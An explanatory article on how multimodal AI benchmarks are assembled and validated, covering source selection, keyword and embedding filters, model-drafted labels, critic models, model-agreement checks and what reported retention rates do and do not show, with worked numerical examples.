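# How multimodal benchmarks are annotated and validated: model pre-labelling, human verification and retention rates

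## What does it take to build a multimodal benchmark?

A multimodal benchmark is a fixed set of questions and answers about images, video, audio or documents. Researchers use it to test multimodal models, which are AI models that take in images, video or audio as well as text. Each item consists of a question, the image, recording or document it refers to, and the answer counted as correct, called the gold label. Researchers score a model by running it on every item and comparing its outputs with the gold labels, so a wrong gold label lowers the score of a model that answers correctly.

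*Cognitive Mismatch in Multimodal Large Language Models for Discrete Symbol Understanding* (Li, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on symbols such as emojis, handwritten characters, circuit diagrams and chemical formulas. One item shows a pine tree emoji beside an apple emoji, and its gold label is "pineapple", which few people would dispute. Another shows a smiling face, a light bulb and a prohibition sign. Its gold label is "Not the brightest bulb", and a model that answered "bright idea" was marked wrong. This item is more open to interpretation, so whoever wrote the label had to choose one phrase and count other readings as errors.

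The same picture can be used with several answer formats. A yes/no version of the pineapple item would ask whether the emojis spell "pineapple". A multiple-choice version would list the word among three wrong ones, a short-answer version would leave a blank, and a free-text version would ask the model to explain how the two pictures combine. Yes/no and multiple-choice answers are easy to score because a program only has to compare letters, but random guessing earns half the points on yes/no items and a quarter on four-option ones. Short answers remove most of the points earned by guessing, but the program has to recognise "pine-apple" as a match. Free-text answers need a grader, which is now usually another model.

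Li, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Multimodal Benchmarks*, which they have since extended to benchmarks published up to November 2026, found 78 benchmarks that use only yes/no or multiple-choice questions, and 76 of those score answers with fixed rules. Of the 21 that ask only for unrestricted text, 18 use a language model as judge. *FAU at ImageCLEF 2026 Task on Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) describes a 2026 competition on exam images that included both kinds of question. On the multiple-choice half, systems picked a letter from A to E and the organisers measured accuracy. On the other half, systems wrote short answers and the organisers ranked the systems by a metric called COMET. COMET rates how closely a text resembles a reference, and an answer with one wrong digit can resemble the reference very closely.

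### The stages and what each can reject

Benchmark builders usually work in six stages: they collect material, filter it, draft questions and answers, run automatic checks, have people review the drafts, and make a final selection. Some teams merge stages or return to earlier ones, but the order matters because each stage can only reject what passed the previous stages.

Nothing is rejected during collection, but the choice of sources limits what a benchmark can cover. One made from exam papers, for example, will contain no street scenes. Filtering then removes off-topic or unusable material before anyone works on questions. For *ERGeoBench* (2026), which tests reasoning and location-finding in street panoramas, people removed indoor scenes, badly blurred or low-resolution images, and views blocked by the camera car.

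Drafting produces the question and a proposed answer. A draft written by a model is a pre-label, which later stages check. Drafts can also be rejected at this stage. For *MOSAIC* (Tsang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model drafted questions about long simulated conversations full of photos, clips and voice notes, where each answer depends on one to three facts scattered through the history. Software then deleted the facts one at a time. If a question could still be answered without a fact it supposedly needed, the pipeline tried to repair it and discarded it if the repair failed.

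Automatic checks are either integrity checks, which need no judgement about the answer, or model checks, which do. The integrity script for *OmniCapBench* (2026), a benchmark of detailed captions for video with sound, tests whether required fields are present, every ID is unique and time stamps fall within bounds. It would pass a caption that describes the wrong event at a valid time. Model checks can make errors of judgement, including rejecting good items. *MMOOC* (2026), whose items test whether a picture can answer the question at all, kept an item only when GPT-4o, o1 and o3 agreed on a verdict. All three are OpenAI models, so they may well make the same mistakes. Tsang and colleagues used a model to test whether each question was answerable, and human reviewers restored 44 items that it had wrongly rejected.

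Human review is the stage most likely to catch a gold label that is well-formed and plausible but false. The reviewers for *MMOOC* checked each item's answer, explanation, category and wording. They fixed small errors, removed invalid items and called in another annotator when they disagreed. A count of "kept" items may therefore include some that reviewers changed.

Builders may drop items in the final selection even if the items are correct. *MMGist* (2026), which draws on 18 older benchmarks, began with a blind run, in which five models answered with the image removed. It dropped items on which the models' average accuracy was above 50%, or above 80% for yes/no questions. It next gave twelve models eight tries at each item with the image and removed items with average accuracy above 90%, because such items no longer separate one model from another. It then looked for anomalous items.

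The amount of human labour varies widely between benchmarks. Trained annotators wrote every item in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of intuitive visual inference, and three rounds of review followed. The pipeline behind *MMBench-Live* (2026) uses almost no human labour and produces an update of about 6,000 items in one to two hours for about $30. The paper cites earlier studies that put the cost of building a dataset of that size manually at thousands to tens of thousands of dollars, and the time at one to two months. Nobody built the same benchmark both ways, so the comparison relies on published estimates, but the gap is wide enough to explain why model drafting has spread.

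### One pipeline from end to end

Li, Kuang and colleagues divided their symbol benchmark, the source of the pineapple example, into 38 sub-tasks across five domains: language (handwritten Chinese), culture (emojis), mathematics, physics and chemistry. Each domain has three levels, which run from recognising a symbol, through combining several, to finding and correcting errors. They report 13,148 items, but the sub-task sizes they list add up to 13,337. The difference of 189 is exactly the size of the sub-task on longer Chinese idioms, so the reported total appears to leave it out.

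Most of the material came from existing datasets. Photographed student essays supplied handwriting with real mistakes, and a collection of idioms written in emojis supplied the culture items. Physics questions came from olympiads, university-level tests and the Chinese college entrance exam. For mathematics, the team started from more than 300,000 examples and picked out those with function plots or geometric figures. The finished benchmark has 2,935 mathematics items, less than 1% of the starting number. The team reused topic tags where a source dataset had them, and elsewhere searched for keywords or asked a language model. The paper refers readers to its supplement for the keyword lists and prompts, but they are not there, so readers cannot repeat this step from the paper alone.

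Drafting differed by domain. For handwriting, the team mostly rearranged existing questions and answers into the three levels. For chemistry, they turned text codes for molecules into drawings and rewrote the questions to fit. Mathematics needed the most new annotation. The team gave a language model explanations and examples of 17 task types, and the model assigned each item initial tags for field, level and task type. Human experts then checked and corrected the tags. The process for physics was much the same.

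A wrong tag of this kind leaves the gold label correct but puts the question under the wrong heading. One of the paper's own examples seems to be such a case. A ball falls onto a second ball that rests on a spring, and the question asks how far the pair sinks. The gold label, 3mg/k, is correct, but reaching it takes energy conservation, a collision and simple harmonic motion. The paper lists the problem under "Mechanical Symbol Recognition", a first-level task meant to test perception. One example cannot show how many of the 595 items in that sub-task are like it. But it matters for the paper's main finding, that models often do worse at recognising symbols than at reasoning with them, because a model could easily get this item wrong through weak mechanics.

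Some items had no existing source to draw on. For error-spotting tasks in physics and chemistry, the team gave annotators with at least a bachelor's degree a correct diagram and had them redraw it with a deliberate mistake, such as an extra atom or a short circuit, and record the mistake. These gold labels are about as reliable as gold labels get, because the annotators recorded errors they had just introduced themselves.

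Validation came next. Software looked for duplicates, missing entries and unreadable image files, and then people reviewed the content. They removed offensive or unnatural emoji expressions, checked that scientific problems and answers were complete and correct, went over the task types and difficulty levels in mathematics, and confirmed that the recorded errors matched the drawings. Li, Kuang and colleagues report that about 96.7% of the data remained after this phase.

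That figure covers only validation. The items that entered validation had already been through the coarse filter and the experts' corrections, and the emoji collection's creators had also filtered it automatically and had people check it before the team used it. The denominator excludes the 300,000 mathematics examples. The figure also combines the software and human steps, so readers can't tell from it how many items the reviewers rejected on content. If validation ended with no more than the roughly 13,000 items in the finished set, the two steps together removed at most about 450.

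When a sub-task seemed to have too few items, the team later collected more sources or had a language model write new samples from example images, task descriptions and templates. They do not state whether these additions went through the same validation, how many reviewers there were, or how often reviewers agreed. They treat the 96.7% retention rate as evidence that their annotation protocol worked. It may be, but a lenient review would also keep nearly everything.

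### How common each method is

The symbol benchmark combines reused media, model tagging, integrity checks and human review, and that mixture is now ordinary. Li, Shao and colleagues recorded how the builders of 358 peer-reviewed benchmarks constructed and filtered their items:

| Method | Benchmarks | Share of 358 |
|---|---|---|
| **Construction** | | |
| Reuse of existing media | 318 | 88.8% |
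| Human authoring | 230 | 64.2% |
| Model-assisted drafting | 211 | 58.9% |
| Generation by rules or programs | 135 | 37.7% |
| **Quality control** | | |
| Human verification | 273 | 76.3% |
| Rule-based filtering | 137 | 38.3% |
| Screening by models | 64 | 17.9% |
| No filtering stage reported | 54 | 15.1% |

The shares overlap because 88.0% of the benchmarks combine at least two construction methods. Screening by models mostly means removing items that models can solve too easily or without the picture. It is still the rarest kind of check, but it rose from 14.7% of benchmarks in 2024 to 20.3% in 2026.

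Li, Shao and colleagues marked any step a paper did not mention as not reported and left it out of the count, so the 76.3% excludes any team that reviewed every item but did not report it. The shares for each method are therefore best read as minimums, and the 15.1% with no filter as a maximum. The sample also excludes preprints that have not passed peer review, and the researchers name several eligible benchmarks that their search missed.

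One person coded the pipelines, after a trial on 30 benchmarks to settle the rules, so there is no measure of inter-annotator agreement, or how often two people working separately would have assigned the same tags. By contrast, *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, divided its articles among 29 reviewers matched by expertise. Having a single coder matters little for a gap as wide as the one between 88.8% and 17.9%, but a few dozen doubtful tags could change the result of a finer comparison.

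Li, Shao and colleagues found documented human checks in 85.8% of the benchmarks that used model drafting and in 62.6% of the rest. They suspect that part of the difference comes from reporting, because conference checklists and referees press authors to disclose human review when a model wrote the items. Still, 30 of the 211 model-drafted benchmarks document no human check. For the others, the tag doesn't distinguish a single quick read from three independent rounds of checking.

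## Where do the candidate items come from, and what does keyword filtering miss?

The candidate pool is everything a team collects or drafts before it rejects anything. Its items come from older datasets, exams and textbooks, the web, the team's own cameras or software, and question writers. Of the 358 benchmarks that Li, Shao and colleagues surveyed, only 38 (10.6%) had builders who captured or generated all the images, sound and video themselves.

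### What each source brings with it

Older datasets take the least work to use as a source because they already include answers. *See2Think* (2026), which tests whether models really use intermediate images when they reason, draws on nine. It maps each dataset's task names onto its own categories, keeps the original pictures where possible, and changes only the question text and answer format.

Reused labels still follow their original definitions, though. Kiritchenko, Nejadgholi and Fraser (2020) point out in *Confronting Abusive Language Online* that some posts marked as hate speech in one dataset would not qualify under the definitions in two other studies. A team that merges such datasets under one heading gets a gold label with more than one meaning, and also inherits any labelling errors. It must also comply with every source's licence, so one non-commercial source can restrict the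 whole benchmark.

Contamination is a bigger worry, because a model trained on a public dataset may recall an answer instead of working it out. Writing new questions about old charts or clips helps only to a limited extent, since the model may have memorised the chart or clip itself, as Li, Shao and colleagues note.

Exam and textbook questions come with answers that someone has already had reason to check. *KorMedMCQA-V* (2026) consists of 1,534 questions with images from the Korean medical licensing exams of 2012 to 2023. The problems in *Classroom Final Exam* (2026) come from courses where instructors had taught and graded them repeatedly, so students had many chances to report wrong answers. But the source also determines the mix of subjects and image types. X-rays make up 28.7% of the Korean exam images and blood smears 2.4%, and 109 of the 144 multimodal course problems are in physics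 or electrical or mechanical engineering. Past papers also tend to circulate online with their answer keys, and the exam board or publisher usually holds the copyright. Exams are also specific to their country, which is why *KMMMU* (2026) used only materials originally written in Korean.

The web supplies scenes that can't be staged. *DisasterBench* (2026), a test of disaster response from drone images, took pictures from public disaster reports, news footage and video-sharing sites. Such material usually comes without answers, and the rights generally stay with whoever made it. It shows what people chose to film and publish, which for news probably means the more dramatic scenes. It can also disappear, and *MetaHarm* (2025), a labelled set of harmful YouTube videos, favoured recent search results because YouTube might soon remove the videos.

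Newly captured media avoid contamination because existing models cannot have trained on them. They cost more, so teams often use them to supplement other sources. *SAFIRE* (2026), a benchmark on fire and smoke, combines public images with data from its creators' own experiments. Software can also generate new media cheaply. Li, Shao and colleagues describe DynaMath, a benchmark whose program redraws mathematical diagrams with new numbers so that memorised answers fail. This method gives exact answers, but the pictures may all look alike.

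Questions written from scratch can target whatever the team wants to test. Humanity's Last Exam, a 2025 benchmark of very hard academic questions, drew on nearly 1,000 specialists. The much smaller *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026) began as an assignment in a graduate AI course. Each student had to propose five questions that people find easy and the leading models of October 2025 got wrong, which produced about 287 raw questions. Each hour of writing adds to the cost, and writers have habits that a model can exploit without looking at the picture, such as making the wrong options a different length from the right one. New questions may also reuse old pictures, as in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, where annotators started each item by choosing an image or clip from an existing pool.

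### How a keyword filter works

The least resource-intensive way to cut down a large source is a keyword filter, which keeps material whose text contains words from a list. *CrisiSense-RAG* (2026), for example, prints its lists. The paper describes a system for assessing hurricane damage, not a benchmark, and the system's builders started from about 24 million tweets.

They wrote an allow list of 22 words, including "flooded", "rescue", "bayou" and "power", and used a program to select every tweet that contained at least one. Many of these tweets had nothing to do with the storm, because music promoters, advertisers and political commentators had borrowed the trending hashtags. So the team read the false matches and built up a block list of 24 words over several rounds. The program dropped any tweet with a blocked word, even if it also contained allowed words. The two lists kept 458,453 tweets,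 or about 1.9%.

The block list includes "love", "heart", "tears" and "president". The filter drops a tweet like "in tears, house flooded, send help" because it contains a block word, even though it also contains two allow words. It also misses "The water is up to our porch", which contains no allow word. A program that matched strings of letters instead of whole words would also drop tweets containing "wind" or "window", because "win" is a block word.

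Keyword filters for multimodal benchmarks usually search captions, titles, transcripts or questions, because they can't search the images themselves. A search for "flood" would miss a photograph of a flooded street captioned "our road this morning".

A filter can be judged by its recall, the share of all relevant records it returns, and its precision, the share of returned records that are relevant. Suppose a pool has 100,000 records, 2,000 of them relevant. The filter has 60% recall and a 3% false-positive rate, meaning it lets through 3% of the irrelevant records.

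- Relevant records returned: 60% of 2,000 = 1,200
- Irrelevant records returned: 3% of 98,000 = 2,940
- Precision: 1,200 / (1,200 + 2,940) = 29%
- Relevant records missed: 2,000 − 1,200 = 800

The filter rejects 97% of the irrelevant records, but seven in ten of its matches are still irrelevant because irrelevant records outnumber relevant ones 49 to 1. If 20,000 of the 100,000 records were relevant, the same filter's precision would be 83%.

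Low precision mostly adds work for reviewers, who have to read 4,140 records to find 1,200 good ones. That is still far better than reading at random, where only one record in 50 is good. The 800 missed records are a bigger problem. They express the subject in other words, so the benchmark ends up with the most obvious cases, and nobody sees the ones that were left out.

The relevant records that the filter misses are also hard to count. It rejected 95,860 records, of which fewer than 1% are relevant. A reviewer who read 1,000 of the rejected records at random would expect to find about eight relevant ones, and with a count that small, the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from roughly 44% to 78%. A useful estimate requires reading several thousand.

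Real collections can look much like this example. Diba, Al-Mohannadi and colleagues (2026), in *DisasterVLG*, gathered over 7 million images from Twitter (now X) using hundreds of keywords, hashtags and event names in several languages. They removed about 2 million duplicates, then used a vision-language model to filter the other 5 million for visible signs of a disaster, which left 1.2 million. If the model classified the images correctly, the keyword search had a precision of about 24%. Its recall is unknown, because a flood photo posted without any of the terms would not be among the 7 million.

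A stricter keyword rule raises precision but lowers recall. For its "open grassland fire" scenario, *SAFIRE* kept only images that matched all four of "grassland", "farm", "flatland" and "burning". An image described only as "burning grassland" would be excluded. If each keyword independently had an 80% chance of appearing with a relevant image, only 41% of relevant images would match all four.

### Two published lists

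Readers can judge a filter only if they can see it. Unlike Li, Kuang and colleagues, two other recent teams printed their keywords.

*M2-Verify* (Ansari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for judging whether a scientific figure supports a claim. Its medical part draws on MedICaT, an older collection of figures from medical papers, and keeps cases where the text states a conclusion with a claim verb. The list has 16 forms of seven verbs, including "show" and "demonstrate". It would miss "There is a mass in the left lobe (Fig. 2)", which is checkable but has no claim verb, and would match "Figure 1 shows the scanner", which claims very little. The medical part holds 15,953 of the benchmark's 469,264 claims, so a fault in this list would affect at most 3.4% of the total.

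*MetaHarm* lists 169 search queries by category of harm, taken from platforms' community guidelines and earlier research. The queries for "information harms" include "chemtrails", "flat Earth conspiracy evidence" and "climate change". The first two will find videos that use the usual names for well-known theories, and the third will surely return many ordinary science programmes. The queries are likely to miss a rumour too new to have a name. They were also entered into YouTube's search engine, so YouTube's ranking did part of the filtering, and running the same queries today would give different videos.

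### What keyword sampling does to topics and classes

Researchers have studied these effects most thoroughly in datasets of abusive social media posts. Offensive posts make up less than 3% of social media content, so a random sample would be nearly all harmless, and dataset builders search for bad language instead. *Hidden behind the obvious* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2022) compared three such datasets, Davidson, Founta and AbuseEval.

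The Davidson team searched for terms from Hatebase, an online lexicon of slurs, and added other posts by the users they found. The Founta team drew a random sample first and then used slurs, swear words and negative sentiment to raise the share of offensive posts. AbuseEval comes from searches for milder phrases such as "you are" and "gun control", along with replies to far-right news and posts that a safe-search filter had hidden. Yin and Zubiaga sorted the posts into abusive (an intentional attack, including hate speech), offensive (crude or upsetting without that intent) and normal. They then checked each post for 1,830 slurs and swear words. Their counts give these shares:

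| | Davidson | Founta | AbuseEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 24,783 | 99,996 | 14,100 |
| Share with a listed word | 99.1% | 31.9% | 14.6% |
| Share abusive or offensive | 83.2% | 32.1% | 32.9% |
| Abusive posts as a share of abusive and offensive posts | 6.9% | 15.5% | 63.1% |
| Share of abusive posts with no listed word | 1.5% | 46.2% | 73.9% |

Searching for slurs gave the Davidson team the mostly offensive posts they wanted, but it mainly brought in crude language. Abuse depends less on particular words, so the more a dataset relies on keywords, the smaller its abusive class is relative to its offensive one. The topics also shift. General swearing is the most common kind of keyword in Founta and AbuseEval, but in Davidson gender slurs are more common than general swearing.

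Some of the contrast comes from the method of comparison. Yin and Zubiaga detected slurs with Hatebase, the same lexicon the Davidson team had searched with, which partly explains a figure near 99%. AbuseEval's abusive class also covers abuse in general, while Davidson's and Founta's cover only hate speech, so it is fairer to compare Davidson's 6.9% with Founta's 15.5%. That gap is smaller but in the same direction, though Founta's annotators worked from looser instructions.

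The last row of the table matters most for a benchmark. A model that missed every abusive post without a listed word would misclassify only 22 of Davidson's 1,430 abusive items, but nearly three-quarters of AbuseEval's. Yin and Zubiaga found that BERT, a language model from 2018, tended to label such posts harmless.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, give a formal account of biased collection. They treat it as rejection sampling, in which a collector draws records one at a time from an unbiased population and throws some back. Take film reviews that contain the word "amazing", and assume that in this population half are positive and half negative. Whenever the collector draws a negative review with the word, they reject it with probability *r* and draw again. Out of 200 such reviews, all 100 positive ones stay, and 100 × (1 − *r*) negative ones do. The positive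 share is then

1 / (1 + (1 − *r*)) = 1 / (2 − *r*).

The share is one half with no rejection, 67% at *r* = 0.5 and 91% at *r* = 0.9. "Amazing" now predicts the label, although it did not in the original population.

Collecting more data the same way doesn't remove the bias, because the share converges to 1 / (2 − *r*) rather than one half. With a mild bias of *r* = 0.1, the share is 52.6%. Among 100 reviews with the word, that is half a standard error from an even split and looks like chance. Among 10,000, it is more than five standard errors away, and a model trained on the data can learn it.

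A keyword filter does not use the label, so it introduces a link between keywords and labels only when a team collects relevant and irrelevant records in different ways. Suppose a team finds disaster images by keyword and takes ordinary images from a general collection. If there were equal numbers of relevant and irrelevant records without a listed word, and the search misses 80% of the relevant ones, 83% of those that remain are irrelevant. A model can then do well by predicting "irrelevant" whenever no listed word appears.

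All of this evidence comes from text and may not fully carry over to images and video. The bias could be weaker there, because the filter reads a caption that the model being tested may never see. It could also be stronger, because people rarely write down what a photograph plainly shows, and a caption filter would miss every photograph whose caption leaves that out.

### Searching without keywords

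Embedding search does not depend on matching exact words. Models such as CLIP and SigLIP turn images and text into lists of numbers, called embeddings, which are close together when the text fits the image. A team types a description or supplies an example image, ranks the pool by similarity and keeps everything above a threshold. This can find the flooded street even though its caption is useless. The choice of threshold trades precision against recall, as the length of a keyword list does.

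These models make different errors, however. Li, Shao and colleagues note that the models are often insensitive to negation, viewpoint and who is doing what to whom, so a search for "a street with no flooding" may return flooded streets. They also warn that strict similarity thresholds can discard pairs of nearly identical pictures with one important difference, which are some of the most useful test items.

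Searching from examples can also carry over their bias. *MexHat* (2026), a dataset of hate speech in Mexican Spanish videos, started from word lists that included 29 terms from Hatebase. It used hand-picked relevant videos to find similar ones on YouTube, then added videos from promising-looking channels and playlists. The later steps can find videos that use none of the listed words, but the seed videos came from the word lists. Following channels also risks filling a dataset with a few people's habits of speech. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey of text datasets, cites a hate-speech dataset whose author bias and topic bias made models trained on it perform worse.

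Benchmark builders often follow a keyword search with a model classifier that checks whether each record belongs, as Diba and colleagues did. *MedFrameQA* (2025), a medical benchmark, prompted a model to check whether each image showed clear medical imaging relevant to the search keyword, whether that imaging filled at least 85% of the picture, and whether any unrelated faces were visible.

Used this way, a classifier can raise precision but not recall. In the worked example, it would remove most of the 2,940 false matches but recover none of the 800 missing records. To find those, the team would have to run the classifier on all 100,000 records instead of 4,140, which is practical for short captions but takes a lot of compute for millions of images or long videos. Even then, the classifier would miss some relevant records. If it fails to recognise a flood in an unusual picture, it discards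 a picture that the models being tested might also have found hard.

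## How does a model draft the labels, and how good are the drafts?

The images, clips and documents that pass the filters still need questions and answers. A model helped produce these in more than half of the benchmarks that Li, Shao and colleagues surveyed. Models can help by tagging, answering or writing questions, and each task leads to different kinds of errors.

In tagging, a model sorts existing items into categories such as topic or difficulty, and a mistake only puts the item in the wrong category, as seems to have happened with the ball-and-spring problem. In answering, the model proposes an answer to an existing question about a picture, so an uncaught error becomes a wrong gold label. In question writing, the model starts from a picture or a source text and produces the question, the answer and the wrong options. It can get the answer wrong here too, but it can also write a question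 that has no correct option, has two, or can be answered without the picture.

Some teams use a model to write only part of each question. Li, Shao and colleagues describe MMMU-Pro, a test of university-level questions with images, for which GPT-4o and Claude added options meant to be wrong until each question had ten instead of four. This lowers the expected score for random guessing from 25% to 10%, but any of the six added options might also be correct.

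### The prompt and the record

The prompts can be very short. *ACT as Human* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents ACT, a method for labelling data with models and a limited amount of human review, and tests it on six datasets that already had human labels. Its published prompt for image classification contains the picture, a numbered list of categories (0 for airplane, 1 for automobile and so on) and an instruction to return only one number in square brackets. For yes/no questions about radiology images, 0 means no and 1 means yes. A longer version has the model write out its reasoning first.

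With a fixed list of labels, a program can reject any reply that isn't on the list and compare the replies of several models, but the list also forces a choice. *MUCH* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2025), a text-only benchmark for spotting false claims in models' answers to factual questions, began with a neutral label for ambiguous claims. The models rarely used it, and it caused most of the disagreements between annotators, so the team dropped it and relabelled everything as correct or incorrect. A model that is unsure now has to pick one of the two, and the team needs another way to find those cases.

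Most of the *MUCH* instructions deal with borderline cases. Dates and quantities under 100 must be exact. A population figure within 10% of the truth counts as correct only if the answer includes a word such as "around". The human annotators who later checked a sample had the same instructions, so their disagreements with the model are less likely to come from different rules. Longer prompts don't always help, though. Wang, Stevens and colleagues (2024) found in *Model-in-the-Loop (MILO)*, a study of AI assistance on Meta's labelling platform, that adding category definitions could make their small model less accurate.

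A useful record for reviewers includes the exact model version, the prompt, any reasoning or confidence score, and the draft before anyone edited it. When a model drafted text answers for MILO, the platform saved both the model's version and the annotator's, so a team can work out how often drafts needed correcting. *ERGeoBench* ties each perception question to a visible region of the street panorama, so reviewers know where to look. Li, Shao and colleagues note that many papers leave out the exact model versions, so readers can't tell whether a model under test also wrote the questions.

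### How often drafts are wrong

A model's labelling accuracy varies by task. GPT-4o, the default drafting model in ACT, labelled 90% of car photographs correctly across 196 car models. On two yes/no tasks, where guessing would get 50%, it scored 70% on radiology questions and 66% on irony in tweets. The open model LLaVA-OneVision got 59% on a smaller sample of everyday photographs, compared with GPT-4o's 88%, but it beat GPT-4o on radiology by 81% to 70%. These are 2024 models, and current ones would surely do better, but a team still can't infer a drafting model's accuracy from its general reputation. Lin and colleagues recommend testing several models on a small human-labelled sample, then using the best one to draft and the second best to look for errors.

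Question writing is harder to score because there is no existing answer to compare with. *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (2025) describes a system that writes whole text benchmarks. People checked 80 of the system's questions at random and found three with the wrong answer marked as correct and three with no correct option, an error rate of 7.5%. With a sample of 80, the true rate could be from about 3% to 15%.

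Some drafts have correct answers but test the wrong thing. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *What are the Essential Factors in Crafting Effective Long Context Multi-Hop Instruction Datasets?*, asked the open model Qwen2-72B for training questions that combine several facts from long documents. Fewer than 35% of the questions did so, over 40% were of poor quality, and over 45% largely repeated one another. A reviewer who checked only the answers would have missed most of these problems. When the team split the work into writing simple questions, picking related ones and merging them, with a checking model screening the output along the way, more than 85% of the results met the standard.

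### Sending only the doubtful drafts to people

If drafts are wrong 10% to 30% of the time, people have to check them, and the saving depends on how many they can safely skip. The drafting model's confidence can help them choose which to skip. In MILO, the model scored each of eight yes/no questions about comments on social media posts, and the screen showed the scores and pre-selected any label that scored 0.5 or more. Wang and colleagues split 46 annotators into two groups, which labelled the same 1,187 comments with and without this help. The help saved about three seconds per comment, or 12%, and accuracy was nearly unchanged, at 96.5% compared with 96.3% without it.

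That accuracy is high mainly because most of the labels are rare. On the question about emotional support, the unassisted group scored 99.7% without finding any of the comments that expert auditors had marked. Assistance raised the share of "meaningful questions" that annotators found from 46% to 67%, but it lowered the share of their "informative" labels that were right from 63% to 40%. The time saving also did not extend to writing. Annotators took 23% longer to answer questions about pictures when a model's answer was on the screen, partly because they had several paragraphs to read first.

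In ACT, after one model has labelled everything, a critic checks each draft before human review. The critic is either another model or the same one with a new prompt. It receives the picture, the list of categories and the draft label, and returns the probability that the label is wrong, to three decimal places. People then review the drafts in order of that probability, highest first, until the budget runs out. In the main experiments, Lin and colleagues used the human labels to count the wrong drafts and set the budget equal to that number. A perfect critic would therefore have found every error, and each correct draft sent for review meant one error missed.

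The shares in this table follow from their dataset sizes and their counts of such false alarms:

| Dataset | GPT-4o drafts correct | Errors found by random review | Errors found with GPT-4o as critic | Errors found with best other critic | Labels correct after review with best other critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car models | 90.4% | 10% | 24% | 34% | 93.7% |
| Emotion in tweets | 82.0% | 18% | 48% | 49% | 90.8% |
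| Irony in tweets | 66.2% | 34% | 39% | 53% | 84.1% |
| Radiology, yes/no | 69.9% | 30% | 57% | 60% | 87.9% |

Critics did much better than chance on three of the four, and they found about half of the errors in two large image datasets. On irony, GPT-4o was hardly better than chance at finding its own mistakes, while the best other model found half of them. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work in which models tended to favour their own output, which may be the reason. Asking critics to reason before giving a number helped fairly consistently, but this did little for most models when they were drafting labels.

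In the radiology row, GPT-4o got about 283 of the 940 questions wrong, and people reviewed 283 drafts. With GPT-4o as its own critic, the review caught 160 of the errors. The other 123 were among the 657 drafts nobody reviewed, so 19% of the unreviewed labels and 13% of all labels were still wrong.

Lin and colleagues report that ACT narrows the gap with human labelling to under 2% on most datasets while saving up to 90% of human costs. This gap is in the accuracy of models trained on the labels. For radiology it was 0.08 points, even though about an eighth of the labels were still wrong. Models can train well despite such errors, especially as Lin and colleagues could give unchecked labels less weight, but the same errors in a benchmark would make its scores less accurate. For 50,000 everyday photographs, they estimate a cost of $600 with GPT-4o in both roles and people reviewing a tenth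 of the images, against $4,000 for people alone.

Critics have been tested less on whole questions. In the check of 80 questions from *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*, a model judge flagged five as faulty, including only three of the six that people had found. *Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2026) uses models to score the quality of 3,200 generated items, 200 for each of 16 types of benchmark. Two models, GPT-6.1-Sol and Seed-2.1-Turbo, rate every item from 1 to 5 on several scales, and the average is multiplied by 20. This average can hide broken items. If 190 of the 200 items got a perfect 5 and ten broken ones got a 1, the score would be 96 out of 100. For audio items, the judges read transcripts and production notes while the models under test hear the recording, so a judge would probably miss a word that nobody can make out.

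### What agreement between models buys

Another common check is to have two models label each item separately and keep only the items on which they agree. This helps less when the models make the same mistakes.

If two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly and their errors are independent, both are right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of items and both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If the errors are also spread evenly over the three wrong options, the models choose the same wrong option in a third of the cases where both are wrong, or 1.3% of all items. The label is therefore correct on 64 / (64 + 1.3) = 98% of the items where the models agree.

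Now suppose both models are wrong on 12% of items and pick the same wrong option in 70% of those cases. Each model is still wrong on 20% of items overall, so each is wrong alone on 8%, and both are right on the remaining 72%. They agree on a wrong answer on 0.7 × 12 = 8.4% of items, so 72 / (72 + 8.4), or about 90%, of the labels they agree on are correct.

| Out of 1,000 items | Independent errors | Shared errors |
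|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 640 | 720 |
| Both wrong, same option | 13 | 84 |
| Both wrong, different options | 27 | 36 |
| Only one model right | 320 | 160 |
| Items kept | 653 | 804 |
| Kept labels that are correct | 98% | 90% |

The pair that shares its mistakes agrees more often, on 80% of items instead of 65%, so a team that took high agreement as a good sign would choose the worse pair. The check is weaker when there are only two possible labels, because two models that are both wrong always agree. Under the same assumptions about how often both models err, 94% of the agreed labels are then correct for the other pair and 86% for the pair that shares its mistakes.

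Two models can realistically make the same errors. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) compared which questions 114 models got right and wrong on text benchmarks. It excluded pairs of models whose results had a correlation of 0.8 or more, and the highest correlation among the remaining pairs was 0.78. The 12% in the example above corresponds to a correlation of 0.5. At 0.78, and with the same 70%, the share of correct labels among those kept would drop to 87%. A typical pair should do better because its correlation would be lower. Some of the correlation may also come from wrong gold labels, which make two models look wrong together when both are right.

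In *MUCH*, small open models produced 6,448 answers, which a program split into 34,145 short claims. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 each labelled every claim correct or incorrect, using three excerpts and the summary box from the relevant Wikipedia page. The labelling cost about $50, and the team estimated that a person would need about 100 hours to do it. *MUCH* kept an answer only if the two models agreed on every claim in it, which left 4,873 answers (75.6%) but only 20,751 claims (60.8%).

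The two percentages differ because long answers contain more claims on which the models can disagree. If two models agree on 95% of claims, an answer with four claims passes 81% of the time and one with twelve passes 54%. By the paper's totals, the ambiguous answers that were removed averaged 8.5 claims, twice the 4.26 in those that stayed. The paper gives 5.30 as the average for the ambiguous answers, but that is the average for all answers before filtering.

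Two people then labelled 200 of the remaining answers. Dentan and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The two people agreed with each other at 0.92 but with the models' shared label at only 0.82 and 0.85, so the labels still fell short of the human standard after filtering. Before filtering, two people had reached only 0.80 on a different sample, so the filter removed many claims that people also find ambiguous. Many of the remaining disagreements arose where the Wikipedia page lacked the information needed. Both models read the same excerpts and come from the same company, so one would expect them to make the same mistakes in these cases.

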